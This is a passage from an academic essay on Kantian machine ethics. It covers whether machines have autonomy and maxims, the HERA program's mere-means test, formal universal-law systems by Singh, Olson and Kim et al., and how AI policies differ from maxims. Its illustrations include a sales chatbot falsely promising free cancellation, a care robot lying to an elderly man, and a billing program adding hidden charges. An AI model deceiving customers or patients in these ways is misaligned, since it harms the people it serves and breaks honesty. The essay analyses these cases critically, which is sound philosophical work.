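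Dieter Schönecker's chapter in the same volume, subtitled "Why Practical Reason Cannot Be Artificial", discusses Kant's argument from moral feelings. Benossi and Bernecker credit him with suggesting that these feelings play an important role in our *knowledge* of the moral law. If he is right, a machine without them might be unable to know what morality requires, as well as lacking a motive to do it. The objection about knowledge is more serious than the one about motives. But Kant derives the moral law from the concept of a rational being as such, and God, as he conceives him, needs no feeling of respect to know it, so perhaps only human beings have to learn of the law through feeling.

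### Two explanations of one piece of behaviour

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, define an autonomous action as behaviour that has two explanations, a causal one in terms of biology or circuitry and one that cites the agent's reasons. They deny that a machine needs feelings, or exemption from causes, to be autonomous. AI researchers usually use the word differently, for a system that operates independently of human control.

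A mosquito's bite has only a causal explanation, because it is unreasonable to suppose that the mosquito thought about its hunger and decided to bite. A hiccup isn't an action either. But if I hold my breath because I have heard that it stops hiccups, I have a reason for my behaviour as well as neurological causes. The reason may be a poor one, as long as it is coherent enough to explain what I did.

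This is the best answer to step 3 of Tonkens's argument. Hooker and Kim mention experiments in which changes in the brain came a few seconds before people decided to move a finger. If having causes meant that a machine's behaviour wasn't action, ours wouldn't be action either. They take the idea of two standpoints from Kant and later philosophers without offering a full argument for it, and they admit that it may not fully resolve the problem of free will. But an opponent who relies on causes alone has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to people.

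Hooker and Kim still set a demanding standard for machines. They hold that the output of a robot's neural network is a cause of its behaviour, not a reason for it. They give the example of a driver who avoids a bridge where he once had an accident. His memory is only a cause if he simply avoids the bridge, but he has a reason if he avoids it because crossing makes him nervous and he dislikes being nervous, even if the bridge is safe. An autonomous robot would have to generate reasons and then check that they satisfy a generalization principle. This principle requires that the agent rationally believe that her reasons are consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting the same way. To check this, the robot would need beliefs about the world and the ability to run thought experiments.

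Hooker and Kim give an example of the overly narrow maxims that cause trouble for Powers's machine. A self-driving ambulance has many separate instructions, each to use its siren for a non-emergency patient on one route between 9 and 10 in the morning. Each instruction passes the test, because drivers wouldn't start ignoring sirens over something so rare. Hooker and Kim reply that the real reason for using the siren is to move patients faster, and that this general plan fails because drivers would ignore sirens if every ambulance followed it. The general plan is the real one because the narrow instructions derive from it, but in this example the designer, not the ambulance, derived them. Hooker and Kim accept that until machines are autonomous, we should apply ethical principles to their designers.

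They go on to argue that a truly autonomous machine must be ethical:

1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are necessary conditions for reasons to be coherent.
4. So autonomous actions cannot be unethical.

They accept that unethical behaviour is therefore not action at all. This is awkward for Kant's mere-means test, because if the man who borrows on a lying promise isn't acting, he has no maxim for the test to condemn. Nobody, human or machine, could ever violate the prohibition on treating people merely as means. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick raised a related problem for Kant in 1888. If we are free only when we follow reason, it is hard to see how wrongdoers can be responsible for what they do.

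Step 3 seems to be the mistake. The borrower's maxim is coherent until we universalise it, so his reasons do explain his behaviour. Without step 3, we can still hold that behaviour may be explained by both causes and reasons, but autonomy in this weaker sense would no longer guarantee that the machine is ethical, because a swindling machine's reasons could also explain what it does.

### What it would take to show that a machine has no maxims

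If Tonkens and the writers who agree with him are right that no machine has Kantian autonomy, then a machine's acts have no moral worth, because it cannot act from duty. Presumably it also has no duties and doesn't deserve blame. Much of Kantian machine ethics would still be possible, and Sanwoolu argues that aligning AI with Kant's principles does not require it to be a moral agent in Kant's sense. A lack of autonomy also doesn't by itself show that a machine has no maxims.

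Manna and Nath compare AI systems to Kant's shopkeeper. They call actions like his amoral, and "neither permissible nor impermissible". But charging a child the same fair price as everyone else is permissible whatever the shopkeeper's motive. He also has a maxim, roughly to keep fixed prices so that customers come back. So his example shows that an agent can have a maxim even when his acts have no moral worth.

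Their claim that AI systems follow hypothetical imperatives is also a problem for the sceptic. For Kant, following such an imperative means willing an end and taking the means because one wills that end, and an agent who does this has a maxim. The sceptic should make the weaker claim that programs contain if-then rules, but no system wills the ends those rules serve.

In a note, Benossi and Bernecker describe Kant's distinction between *humanity*, the capacity to set ends, and *personality*, the capacity to give oneself laws and obey them. Arguments that machines lack autonomy are arguments that they lack personality. But a maxim like the borrower's seems to require only the capacity to set an end and choose a means to it. Some Kantians would reply that humanity and personality are inseparable, because nobody can really set an end without being able to ask whether it is worth pursuing, but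 that claim would need a separate argument. The sceptic needs a premise that connects lacking autonomy to lacking maxims, and the literature on machines suggests at least three.

In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant writes that an incentive can determine a free will only if the person has taken it up into his maxim. Kantians call this the incorporation thesis. It suggests that a being that cannot accept or reject an incentive has impulses but no maxims. If machines cannot do this, they resemble animals as Kant describes them, which represent what they want and bring it about but whose impulses settle what they do. This is probably the sceptic's best argument. But the sceptic would have to show that the machine cannot reject an incentive, and showing that its behaviour has causes isn't enough. Better evidence would be that the machine never gives up a goal for any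 reason. Evidence that a machine can reject an incentive is harder to interpret, because even a chess program abandons one line of play for another, and few people would call that rejecting an incentive.

Chakraborty and Bhuyan write that inclinations give rise to maxims. If all maxims arose this way, a machine without inclinations would have none, but Kant's grieving man acts on a maxim of helping others though no inclination moves him to. The sceptic has better support in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, where Kant says that the concept of a maxim applies only to finite beings, whose choices do not automatically agree with the moral law. This excludes God, but it would not exclude a car whose rule for comfort can conflict with its rule for protecting life.

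If Benossi and Bernecker are right that robots follow rules blindly, then the sceptic is right, because a system that represents no principle cannot act on one. Their claim is partly empirical, though, and may be true of some systems and false of others. We could test a particular system by looking for an internal representation of the circumstance, the action and the purpose, and checking whether changing the purpose changes what the system does. A positive result might not satisfy someone who thinks that acting on a principle requires consciousness, but that objection would rest on consciousness rather than autonomy.

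Even if machines have no maxims, they might still use people merely as a means. Accounts based on the other person's ability to refuse require an intention but not a maxim. On such an account, a six-year-old who fakes tears to get her brother's cake seems to use him merely as a means. She may have little or no responsibility, since some Kant scholars hold that children are not full moral persons, but she still intends to deceive him. If the sales chatbot promises free cancellation to win subscriptions, it may resemble her in this respect. To reject the comparison, the sceptic must show either that the chatbot intends nothing or that intention without a maxim is not enough.

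Fahmy's account exempts any machine without duties, which gives the sceptic a shorter argument. Tonkens's argument about freedom would then be enough, if it worked. But the account would also exempt the six-year-old if she is too young to have duties, so anyone who thinks she used her brother merely as a means has a reason to reject it.

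## Lindner and Bentzen's program for judging who is used merely as a means

A computer can be used to apply Kant's mere-means test to someone's action without first settling whether the computer is a moral agent. Felix Lindner of the University of Freiburg and Martin Mose Bentzen of the Technical University of Denmark wrote a program that does this, and they set out its definitions in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018). They call their work a rational reconstruction of what they take to be Kant's central ideas and say they are not aiming for a correct interpretation of Kant. A shorter conference version with the same title (Bentzen and Lindner, 2017) states some of the verdicts more fully.

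Lindner and Bentzen avoid the difficulties that made this test look harder to program than a consistency test. They have a human modeller list the persons, they define use in terms of cause and effect, and they leave out agreement.

### What the modeller writes down

Their introductory example is switching on a light to read. Pressing the switch is the action, and a working bulb is the background condition. The modeller writes one rule for each consequence:

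lightOn := press and not bulbBroken

canReadBook := lightOn

Every item is either true or false, and no item may depend on itself, even indirectly. The program can therefore start from the action and the background conditions and work out everything that follows.

The modeller also lists the people involved, including the agent, and records which actions and consequences affect each person, and whether for better or worse. Each action also gets a list of goals. In this example, the only goal is being able to read. The action, background conditions and goals roughly match the action, circumstance and purpose in a Kantian maxim. The purpose has a separate role here, whereas it was just another condition in the simple notation for Powers's machine.

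The program counts one event as a cause of another if both happen and the later one would not have happened without the earlier one, which philosophers call but-for causation. It checks this by setting the earlier event to false and recalculating. This definition gives odd results when something else would have produced the same outcome. Lindner and Bentzen mention a man who is about to die of poison when someone shoots him. The shot isn't a but-for cause of his death, because he would have died anyway.

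*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes a case where this definition of cause affects the verdict. The crew of an overloaded boat throws the heaviest person overboard to save the other three. He would have drowned with them if the boat had sunk, so on this definition throwing him into the sea does not cause his death. The paper's version of the principle of double effect, which forbids harming someone as a means to a good result, therefore permits throwing him overboard.

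### The definitions

An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively.

Lindner and Bentzen give two definitions of treating a person as a means, called Reading 1 and Reading 2. It is easier to remember them as the narrow and the broad reading:

- On the narrow reading, the action treats a person as a means if the action itself, or something it causes, both affects that person and is a cause of one of the goals.
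- On the broad reading, it is enough that the action itself, or something it causes, affects the person.

Let a be the action, p a person, g a goal of the action, and v either the action or one of its consequences. If ⇝ stands for "is a but-for cause of", the definitions are:

Means₁(p): for some v and some g, a ⇝ v, v affects p, and v ⇝ g

Means₂(p): for some v, a ⇝ v and v affects p

End(p): some g affects p positively, and no g affects p negatively

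The program permits an action if, for every person p, Means(p) implies End(p). Whoever serves as a means must also benefit from a goal.

The model contains only what the agent knows about, so an agent does not count as using people she affects without realising it. This agrees with Kleingeld's judgement about the woman who sits on a comatose man, mistaking him for a bag. Lindner and Bentzen think the narrow reading is probably closest to what people ordinarily mean by treating someone as a means, and the broad reading is closer to what some people expect from Kantian ethics. They let the modeller choose either reading.

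Even the narrow reading covers more than using someone in the ordinary sense. An usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a falling child does not use the spectator in that sense. But if the modeller records that the shove itself affects the spectator negatively, the narrow reading counts the spectator as a means, because the shove helps cause the rescue. If the modeller instead attaches the harm to the spectator's bruise, recorded as a separate consequence, the spectator is not a means, because the bruise does not help save the child. The program therefore forbids the shove in the first model and permits it in the second, although both models describe the same event.

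### Two examples under both readings

In the trolley problem, a runaway tram is heading for five people, and an agent can pull a lever to divert it to another track, where it will kill one person. In Lindner and Bentzen's model, each of the five people's survival is a goal of pulling the lever.

The narrow reading permits pulling the lever, because the one person's death is a consequence of pulling it but does not help to save the five. The broad reading forbids it, because pulling the lever causes something that affects the one person, and none of the agent's goals benefits that person.

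Bentzen and Lindner add that both readings permit doing nothing. The model treats refraining as a separate action with no consequences, so it affects nobody. Lindner and colleagues want refraining never to cause harm directly, although it may let harm happen. The comparison therefore depends on a moral assumption that the modeller builds in before the program applies either reading.

The broad reading is hard to accept as an account of *using* people. Suppose a driver brakes for a child and delays a bus behind her car. If none of the driver's goals benefits the passengers, then on this reading she has treated them merely as means, and the program forbids her to brake. One might want everyone an action affects to count for something, but a rule to that effect would have to let the driver weigh a short delay against a child's life.

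The two readings agree on Kant's lying promise. Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice, intending to keep the money forever. The model has one action, borrowing, and one consequence, keeping the money, which is also the goal. Both affect Bob positively and Alice negatively. Alice is a means on the narrow reading because the borrowing affects her and brings about Bob's goal, while the broad reading requires only that it affect her. No goal benefits her, and Bob's goal harms her, so the program forbids the action.

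This is the verdict Kant wanted, but the model includes neither the promise nor Alice's belief in it. The modeller could replace the word "borrow" with "steal" and leave every other entry the same. The program reaches its verdict because the lender loses money and gets nothing in return, whereas Kant's reason is that she cannot share the borrower's end.

Lindner and colleagues describe a care robot whose task is to get the elderly Mr. Smith to exercise. It tells him, falsely, that it will be sent to the junkyard if it fails. He believes this and exercises, and his health improves. The principle of double effect forbids the lie because it uses a false belief as a means to a good result. But if we apply the 2018 definitions with Mr. Smith's health as the goal, the program permits the lie on both readings, because the rule requires only that someone used as a means also benefit from the goal,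 as he does.

Most Kantians would disagree with this verdict. On O'Neill's and Korsgaard's accounts, deceiving Mr. Smith wrongs him because he has no chance to decide whether to take part, and his better health doesn't change that. Lindner and Bentzen define an end in terms of benefit, whereas Kant's idea that persons are ends concerns their capacity to set ends for themselves.

The rule is sometimes stricter than Kant's formula. Lindner and Bentzen accept that a taxi passenger must have the goal that the driver earns money, whereas Kant's formula only requires her to pay the fare. They also accept that someone defending himself against a murderer must aim to keep the murderer out of jail.

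### The duty to help

The duty to help others is one of Kant's imperfect, or wider, duties. In Lindner and Bentzen's example, Alice is drowning, and Bob can rescue her or refrain. The goal of rescuing her is that she does not drown, and refraining has no goals. Both readings permit Bob to rescue her, and both also permit him to refrain, because he isn't using Alice for anything if he walks past.

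Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a "meritorious principle", which requires the agent to choose, from the actions that the mere-means rule permits, one whose goals benefit the most people. Rescuing Alice benefits her and refraining benefits nobody, so Bob must rescue her. If several actions tie, the agent may choose freely or at random. They also suggest a possible second condition, that the agent protect as many people as possible from harm caused by circumstances, which would also require Bob to rescue Alice.

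The principle gives the right answer for Alice, but it removes the latitude that Kant leaves in an imperfect duty, because the agent must always do whatever benefits the most people, except in a tie. It also counts people regardless of how much each one benefits. If Bob could instead give a sticker to each of ten children who would enjoy it, the principle would require him to give out the stickers and let Alice drown. With the principle added, the two readings require opposite actions in the trolley problem. The agent must pull the lever on the narrow reading, since its goals benefit five people, and must not pull it on the broad one.

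Lindner and Bentzen also discuss a case their program cannot handle. Bob could become a great artist, but he would rather be lazy and enjoy life. Kant thinks Bob has a duty to himself to develop his talents. Both options have a goal that benefits Bob, and neither uses anyone in a way the program forbids, so the program has no basis for choosing between them. Lindner and Bentzen decline to solve this by adding people who would enjoy Bob's art, because that would turn Bob's duty to himself into a duty to others.

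### The HERA software

HERA, short for Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent, is a software library that includes this Kantian rule alongside utilitarianism, the principle of double effect and others. The user models a situation in a short text file, and the program checks whether it meets the conditions of a chosen principle. The program can always finish the check because the model contains a finite number of true-or-false items and no loops. *Machine Ethics*, a set of slides for a University of Edinburgh practical class, gives students the task of modelling the suicide and false promise cases.

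The 2018 article prints the file for the suicide case. Bob is in great pain and wants to kill himself. The file contains one action, "suicide", one consequence, "dead", and this line for the goal:

"goals": {"suicide": ["dead"]}

In the program, the suicide affects Bob, but being dead affects nobody. The program classifies the suicide as treating Bob as a means but not as an end, and as impermissible. Lindner and Bentzen reason that death destroys Bob, so he cannot benefit from it. By contrast, the program permits a man to amputate his leg to survive, because survival benefits him.

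But Bob wants to die to escape the pain. A modeller could add "pain ends" to the consequences, record that it affects Bob positively, and make it the goal in place of "dead", and the program would then permit the suicide. Kant would object that this treats Bob's life as a mere means to comfort, but the program has no way to detect this because it accepts whatever benefits the file lists. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, criticises Lindner and Bentzen for basing moral evaluation on an "informal and subjective notion of affect". The criticism is fair, and a similar one applies to the list of goals.

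### Changing only the goal

Lindner and Bentzen use an example about flowers to show how the list of goals affects the program's verdict. Bob gives Alice flowers, Alice is delighted, and seeing her delight makes Celia happy. In their first model, Celia's happiness is Bob's only goal. Alice's happiness causes Celia's, so Alice is a means. None of Bob's goals benefits Alice, so the program classifies the gift as impermissible.

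The other model differs only in adding Alice's happiness to Bob's goals. Bob gives the same flowers, and both women are just as happy. Alice is still a means, but she is now also an end, so the program permits the gift. Each model gets the same verdict on either reading.

The verdict should depend on the goal, since Kant's tests apply to maxims. Suppose the agent in the trolley problem pulls the lever because the person on the other track is an enemy he wants dead. If we make that person's death the only goal, even the narrow reading forbids pulling the lever. Most people would also think worse of this agent than of someone who wants to save the five.

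It is more doubtful that a bad goal should make the action itself impermissible. Suppose Bob rescues Alice from drowning only for a reward he gets if she survives, and the modeller enters the reward as his only goal. Alice's survival is then a means to the reward, and the goal itself does not benefit her. The program therefore classes rescuing her as impermissible and letting her drown as permissible. A robot with the same goal that followed the program would let her drown. Kleingeld avoids this result by judging the maxim and the outward action separately, whereas the program gives one verdict for both.

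### Whose goal the program judges

When the model describes a person, the goal list is a claim about that person that may be false. We could test whether Bob cares about Alice's happiness for its own sake by seeing whether he still gives her flowers when Celia is away. If he stops, the first model probably describes him better. The program never runs such a test, and it would still return a verdict if the modeller had guessed Bob's goals wrongly.

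It is less clear what would make the list of goals true of a machine. Lindner and colleagues built a robot called IMMANUEL that uses HERA to discuss moral dilemmas. The software works out a judgement from a stored model and an ethical principle, and the robot expresses it with stored movements and patterns of speech. When the robot discusses the trolley problem, the goals in the model are those its designers gave an imagined bystander, not the robot's own.

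The care robot in the case of Mr. Smith is supposed to have its own goals, but the modellers write those down too. Lindner and colleagues say that having to build these models by hand is a limitation. They propose that a robot could learn what people value by watching them praise and condemn things. In one example, the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to cake being good, and raises it to 0.8 after seeing someone praise a cake. But this method leaves the intentions in the model fixed. They leave uncertainty about causes and intentions to future work, along with having robots acquire the models by observing actions or talking to people.

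It would be more plausible to call the goals on the list the machine's own if they also controlled what it did. Suppose a robot searches for actions that would achieve the goals on its list. If deleting "Mr. Smith is healthy" makes the robot stop encouraging him to exercise, there is some reason to say that it was acting for the sake of his health, even though its designers chose that goal.

A modeller could describe the sales chatbot that falsely promises free cancellation by entering "the customer subscribes" as its only goal and recording that the promise reassures the customer, who then subscribes and later has to pay a fee. The program forbids the promise because no goal benefits the customer. If the company adds "the customer feels reassured" to the goals, the program permits the promise as long as the fee remains a side effect, even though the chatbot has not changed. If the company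 knows that the added goal has no influence on what the chatbot says, the false description and the maxim behind it are the company's.

Training produced the chatbot's policy, so nobody wrote a list of goals into it. Researchers would need evidence of its goals, and in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward, MacDermott and colleagues propose inferring them from behaviour. Lindner and Bentzen's program could use the results of such work. Lindner and Bentzen show that a computer can apply one version of the mere-means test once somebody has supplied the goals, the causes and the effects on each person. They assume that the agent has goals and that the modeller has listed them correctly.

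If a system has no goals, the modeller has to leave the list of goals empty, and the two readings give opposite results. On the narrow reading, nobody is a means because there is no goal for anyone to serve, so the program permits whatever the system does. On the broad reading, everybody the system affects is a means and nobody is an end, so the program forbids even an automatic floodgate that closes and saves a village. The narrow result follows directly from a definition that makes goals necessary for using someone, so it gives the sceptic no independent reason to think that a system without goals cannot use people merely as means. It also leaves open whether any particular AI system has goals.

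## Programs that prove whether a rule could be a universal law

Unlike Lindner and Bentzen's program, Kant's universal law test doesn't require a list of who benefits from an action, because a maxim fails the test by producing a contradiction. Logicians have good tools for finding contradictions, and researchers have proposed at least three formal systems that apply the test. Each system depends on a decision about what kind of contradiction counts.

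### Three readings of "contradiction"

Kantians disagree about what exactly goes wrong when the borrower imagines everyone making false promises. In a 1985 article, *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Korsgaard distinguished three readings:

- On the *logical* reading, the action becomes inconceivable. If everyone short of money promised falsely, the practice of promising would die out, and nobody could make a false promise any more.
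- On the *teleological* reading, the maxim conflicts with a natural purpose. Kant argues in this way against suicide from self-love, because he takes the purpose of self-love to be the furthering of life.
- On the *practical* reading, the action stops working. The borrower could still say the words, but he would get no money, so the universal law would defeat his own purpose.

These readings can lead to different verdicts on violence. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, discusses a mother who kills her crying children so that she can sleep. Killing doesn't depend on a convention, so it would remain possible however common it became, and there is no contradiction on the logical reading. There is one on the practical reading, because the mother who wills to sleep also wills to be alive, and if all mothers acted this way, her own might have killed her. This verdict is right, but the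 reason for it is strange because it concerns the danger to the mother rather than what she does to her children.

Stapleford (2007) argues in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative* that the logical reading is more faithful to Kant's text. Singh and Olson both choose the practical reading, so their systems can't evaluate an action without information about its purpose.

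### Action plans in modal logic

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, replace the maxim with an "action plan":

C(a) ⇒ₐ A(a)

C(a) lists agent a's reasons, and A(a) is the action. The arrow means that a takes those reasons to justify the action. Unlike the simple notation for Powers's machine, the arrow expresses that the agent acts for those reasons. The reasons must also be the most general ones the agent considers sufficient, which rules out maxims that fit only one person on one day.

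The test is written in modal logic, which adds operators for what is possible or necessary:

◇ₐ P[(for every x: C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) and C(a) and A(a)]

P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". A plan passes if a can rationally believe that everyone could adopt it while a's own reasons still apply and a still acts on them.

Suppose a customer steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone stole for these reasons, shops would install security and he could no longer get away with it. One of his reasons would then be false, so the plan fails. The theft would still be conceivable but no longer a safe way to get a watch, so this test is closest to the practical reading.

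Kim and colleagues want to avoid deriving what people ought to do from what they do. They use an ethical principle to determine which proposition has to be true, and observation to determine whether it is. In the theft example, researchers could ask shop owners how they would respond if stealing became widespread. The logical notation makes the question precise but doesn't include a deductive system for answering it.

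The formula also seems too weak to condemn the thief, because it is physically possible that everyone steals and one shop still leaves its watches unguarded. Kim and colleagues rely on such remote possibilities in another example, where a driver brakes hard for a pedestrian with a second car close behind. They hold that braking does not violate the second driver's autonomy, because he might avoid a collision, even if this is improbable. If the thief may also rely on an improbable outcome, his plan passes. To rule it out, the test would have to refer to what he can reasonably expect, and the formula contains no threshold for that.

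### Singh's theorem prover

Singh used Isabelle, a program that checks logical proofs and can search for them. She started from an existing logic for sentences of the form "A is obligatory in context B" and added about 100 lines, including Kant's test as an axiom. A maxim in her system consists of circumstances, an act and a goal, written (C, A, G). The borrower's maxim is to make a false promise when short of cash in order to get easy money.

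The test depends on four definitions:

1. An agent *wills* a maxim if, in every possible world where C holds, the agent does A.
2. A maxim is *effective* if G holds in exactly those worlds where the agent wills it.
3. A maxim is *not universalizable* if it would not be effective were everyone to will it.
4. A well-formed maxim that is not universalizable is *prohibited*.

Her main example contrasts lies with jokes. Both involve knowingly saying something false, but only the liar's goal requires someone to believe it. She assumes that if everyone uttered a given falsehood, nobody would believe it. Universal lying would therefore defeat the liar's goal, but people could still joke. Isabelle verified proofs that lying is prohibited and that joking is permissible.

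While programming the system, Singh found that it became inconsistent if the axiom covered maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast," so she restricted the axiom to well-formed maxims. The inconsistency could happen because everyone wills this maxim automatically, since whoever eats breakfast eats breakfast, but its goal fails in any world where the agent skips breakfast. The maxim is therefore not effective, and the axiom prohibits it. The agent would then have a duty not to eat breakfast when he is already eating it, which conflicts with the underlying logic's principle that one can do whatever one ought to do. Singh concludes that such maxims cannot guide action and are the wrong sort of thing to test.

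She describes a maxim as well formed if its circumstances do not already contain the act or the goal. The formula she prints is much stronger. It negates "if C, then A" in every world, which in standard logic means that C is true and A is false in every world. The agent therefore never performs the act and so never wills the maxim, which means it is never true that everyone wills it. The statement that the maxim would be ineffective if everyone willed it is then true only because that condition never holds, so the axiom, taken literally, prohibits every well-formed maxim.

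Her printed proof about lying is consistent with this. It cites the form of the maxim and the assumptions that the maxim is well formed and that its circumstances hold, but not the definition of a lie or the assumption about trust. The same steps would also prove that joking is prohibited, so her proof that joking is permissible can hold only if its assumptions contradict one another.

The obvious repair is to require only that the circumstances do not *guarantee* the act or the goal, but both verdicts would then need new proofs. Singh ran eight tests of how well her system matches Kantian ethics, and it passed them all. They check, for example, that obligations never conflict and that the system can prohibit violence. None checks that the system permits an innocent maxim, and such a test might have exposed the problem.

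### The Formula of the Universal Law Logic

Olson's Formula of the Universal Law Logic, published in April 2026, keeps the action and the purpose but leaves out the circumstances, because they make it too easy to tailor a maxim until it passes. A maxim has the form

For(action, purpose)

A maxim is permissible if an agent can will both the maxim and its universal version without contradiction. Olson presents written proofs rather than a running program.

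In the main example, Karli makes a false promise to Jan in order to get money for travel. The universal version is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. The proof adds three facts:

- Someone else also wants travel money.
- A promise to repay gets the money only if the other person believes it.
- People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

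Since someone else wants travel money, the universal law implies that somebody makes a false promise. So nobody believes promises to repay, and Karli's promise does not get her the money. She wills this consequence when she wills the universal law. But acting *for* a purpose implies taking the action to be a cause of it, so when she wills her maxim she also wills that the promise gets her the money. The two things she wills contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

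The assumption about belief is too strong. It implies that a single false promise anywhere destroys everyone's trust, so Karli's own lie would produce the contradiction without the universal law. The logic can also forbid honest borrowing. If the background facts include one false promise by a stranger, nobody believes any promise to repay, and Karli may not borrow even on a promise she means to keep. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional lies and plans to add expressions for "few" and "most". The universal law would then be needed to produce the contradiction, because one lie would leave most people's trust intact and universal lying would not.

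The logic also covers Kant's imperfect duties. Suppose Karli never helps anyone, in order to have time for leisure. If everyone who wanted leisure did this, nobody would help anyone. Olson assumes that nobody stays alive without help from others and that a person must be alive to will anything. Karli therefore wills both that she is alive and that she is not. The logic turns this prohibition into a duty by reversing the action and keeping the purpose, so Karli must help somebody *in order to have time for leisure*. This differs from Kant's duty to help, which requires her to care about other people's ends.

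### McDonald's objection

In *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (2022), the philosopher Fritz McDonald criticises the system of action plans for lacking the mere-means test. Besides the universal law test, the system requires an agent to choose the plan with the most expected utility among those that pass the other tests, and not to interfere with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent. McDonald argues that a plan can meet all three requirements and still be wrong.

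In McDonald's case Lock, buyers of a self-driving car agree that it will keep them locked in unless they are about to do whatever benefits the most people. They have consented, everyone could sign such a contract, and McDonald stipulates that it maximizes utility. Yet each buyer has agreed to let the car treat his future self merely as a means to utility. In Veer, everyone agrees that a car about to crash may swerve into a pedestrian, or into a group smaller than the number of people inside. McDonald holds that this treats the pedestrians merely as means.

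Lock is a better example than Veer, because the passengers in Veer would be just as safe if the pedestrian were not on the pavement. Nobody uses him under the definition that requires an agent to intend the person's presence to contribute to the end, although killing him may well be wrong. McDonald based the case on the philosopher John Harris's survival lottery, which does need people as means because it kills them for their organs.

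This disagreement about Veer partly supports McDonald's main point. McDonald argues that it takes ethical insight to recognise a person, or to distinguish using someone as a means from using them merely as a means. He doubts that neural networks trained to classify objects could supply that insight. A program might distinguish humans from everything else perfectly and still lack the concept of a person, which philosophers define in incompatible ways. The other two systems also lack this concept. Each has a category for agents, and "everyone" in the universal law covers whatever the programmer puts in that category. But others can wrong a baby, even though a baby cannot act on a maxim.

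Hooker and Kim give a partial reply in an earlier paper, *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. They treat the human programmer as the agent and accept that humans must identify the plans and apply the principles. The machine then needs no insight into persons, because an engineer has already decided which rules to give it. This helps if the engineer can foresee the situations the machine will meet, but much less if the machine has to classify a new situation by itself.

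Hooker and Kim add that their method calls on human judgement "only in matters of fact", which is hard to accept. Olson points out that if we truthfully describe Karli's murder of Jan as destroying a collection of cells, the maxim may pass. Someone has to see that this description leaves out what matters, and Olson thinks this probably takes moral judgement.

McDonald's narrower objection is that the action-plan test only detects plans that could not work if everyone adopted them, so a plan to ignore people in need passes. This objection is easier to answer, because Olson's argument, which starts from what every will requires, shows that a formal system can deal with such cases, even though the duty it derives has the wrong purpose.

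### Whether a policy is a maxim

All of these systems start from a maxim or plan that somebody has written down. Engineers build most AI systems differently. They give a system objectives, rewards and penalties, and it gradually learns behaviour that satisfies them (Wright, *Humanity Compatible*, 2023). The result is a policy, which links situations to actions but, unlike a maxim, does not include a purpose.

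Kant's shopkeeper could charge fair prices from duty or for profit, and a record of every sale would show the same policy either way. The two maxims lead to different actions only where cheating would pay and go unnoticed. Suppose a tourist who cannot read the price list hands over a large banknote minutes before her ship leaves. A shopkeeper acting from duty gives her the right change, while one acting for profit has no business reason to.

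Even this case may not settle the question, because the shopkeeper may not believe that he can cheat unnoticed. If he suspects that a competitor sent the tourist to check on him, he may give the right change for profit. A shopkeeper who believes that God punishes every cheat will never think himself unobserved, so he may act exactly like the dutiful one in every possible situation, but from fear. A complete policy can therefore still fit more than one maxim. Overcharging is ambiguous too. A pricing program that overcharges the tourist may do so to raise profits, or it may just have learned to charge more when it detects a large banknote.

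Singh's definition of willing doesn't address this problem, because it mentions the circumstances and the act but not the goal. Policies would very easily count as maxims under it. A thermostat that switches on the heating whenever the room is cold would will the maxim of doing so to keep people warm, but it would equally will the maxim of doing so for any other goal.

Testing policies is still useful, because a policy is often all that outsiders can examine and it may be enough for judging outward conduct. The sales chatbot's false promise of free cancellation deceives customers whatever the chatbot's purpose. A policy can also be evidence of a purpose. If the promise stops producing subscriptions and the chatbot switches to a false discount that does produce them, the aim of selling subscriptions explains the pattern better than any single rule about cancellation.

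But the practical reading cannot be applied to a policy alone, because it tests whether a universal law would defeat the policy's purpose. If we say that the chatbot promises free cancellation to sell subscriptions, its policy fails, because customers would stop believing such promises. If the purpose is instead to keep the conversation going, the policy may pass, because customers might keep chatting with a chatbot they did not believe. Only the logical reading avoids choosing a purpose, but it has difficulty ruling out violent acts.

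The tester also has to decide how to describe the policy. Kim and colleagues suggest that engineers could extract rules that approximate what a machine-learning system does and perhaps test those. But the same records could fit both a rule to promise free cancellation to customers who hesitate and a rule to tell customers whatever makes them subscribe. When a person's plan has several descriptions, we can ask which reasons he takes to justify the action, but it is uncertain whether the chatbot takes anything to justify what it does.

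### When every copy follows the same policy

AI systems make part of Kant's thought experiment real, because a company can run one policy in millions of copies and engineers can watch what happens. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) gives a version of its test that suits this situation. In the earlier example of ambulances that use their sirens without an emergency, the formula covers every ambulance that one agent directs and every other agent who directs ambulances. For a self-driving ambulance, the agent is the designer of the software.

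Universalizing a policy in this way tests whether it defeats its own purpose when many copies follow it, which an engineer would miss by testing a single copy. A navigation app may save one driver ten minutes by sending him down a side street, but if a hundred thousand copies do the same, the street fills with cars.

But whether a rule defeats its purpose when everyone follows it is a poor test of whether anyone does wrong. An app that sends everyone to the same quiet café defeats its purpose, yet the crowding wrongs nobody. If a person went there for the quiet, Kantians would say that his real maxim was more flexible, perhaps to eat wherever it is quiet, and everyone can act on that. They can say the same of the app only if it or its designer has such a maxim.

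A policy can also work in every copy and still be wrong. Suppose a billing program adds four cents to each invoice, and no customer ever checks. A million copies could do this for years without any of them failing. In Kant's imagined world, everyone knows the law, so customers would check their bills and refuse to pay the extra four cents. Running many copies does not reveal this failure, because the public may not know the rule the copies follow.

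Even when every copy of a company's AI system follows a rule, not everyone is following it. A company that runs one ambulance in fifty could use its sirens on every trip, and other drivers would probably keep making way, because most sirens would still mean an emergency. The policy would work for the company only because its competitors did not follow it. Kant's test rules out making this kind of exception for oneself, but the company's own records would not show that it had made one.

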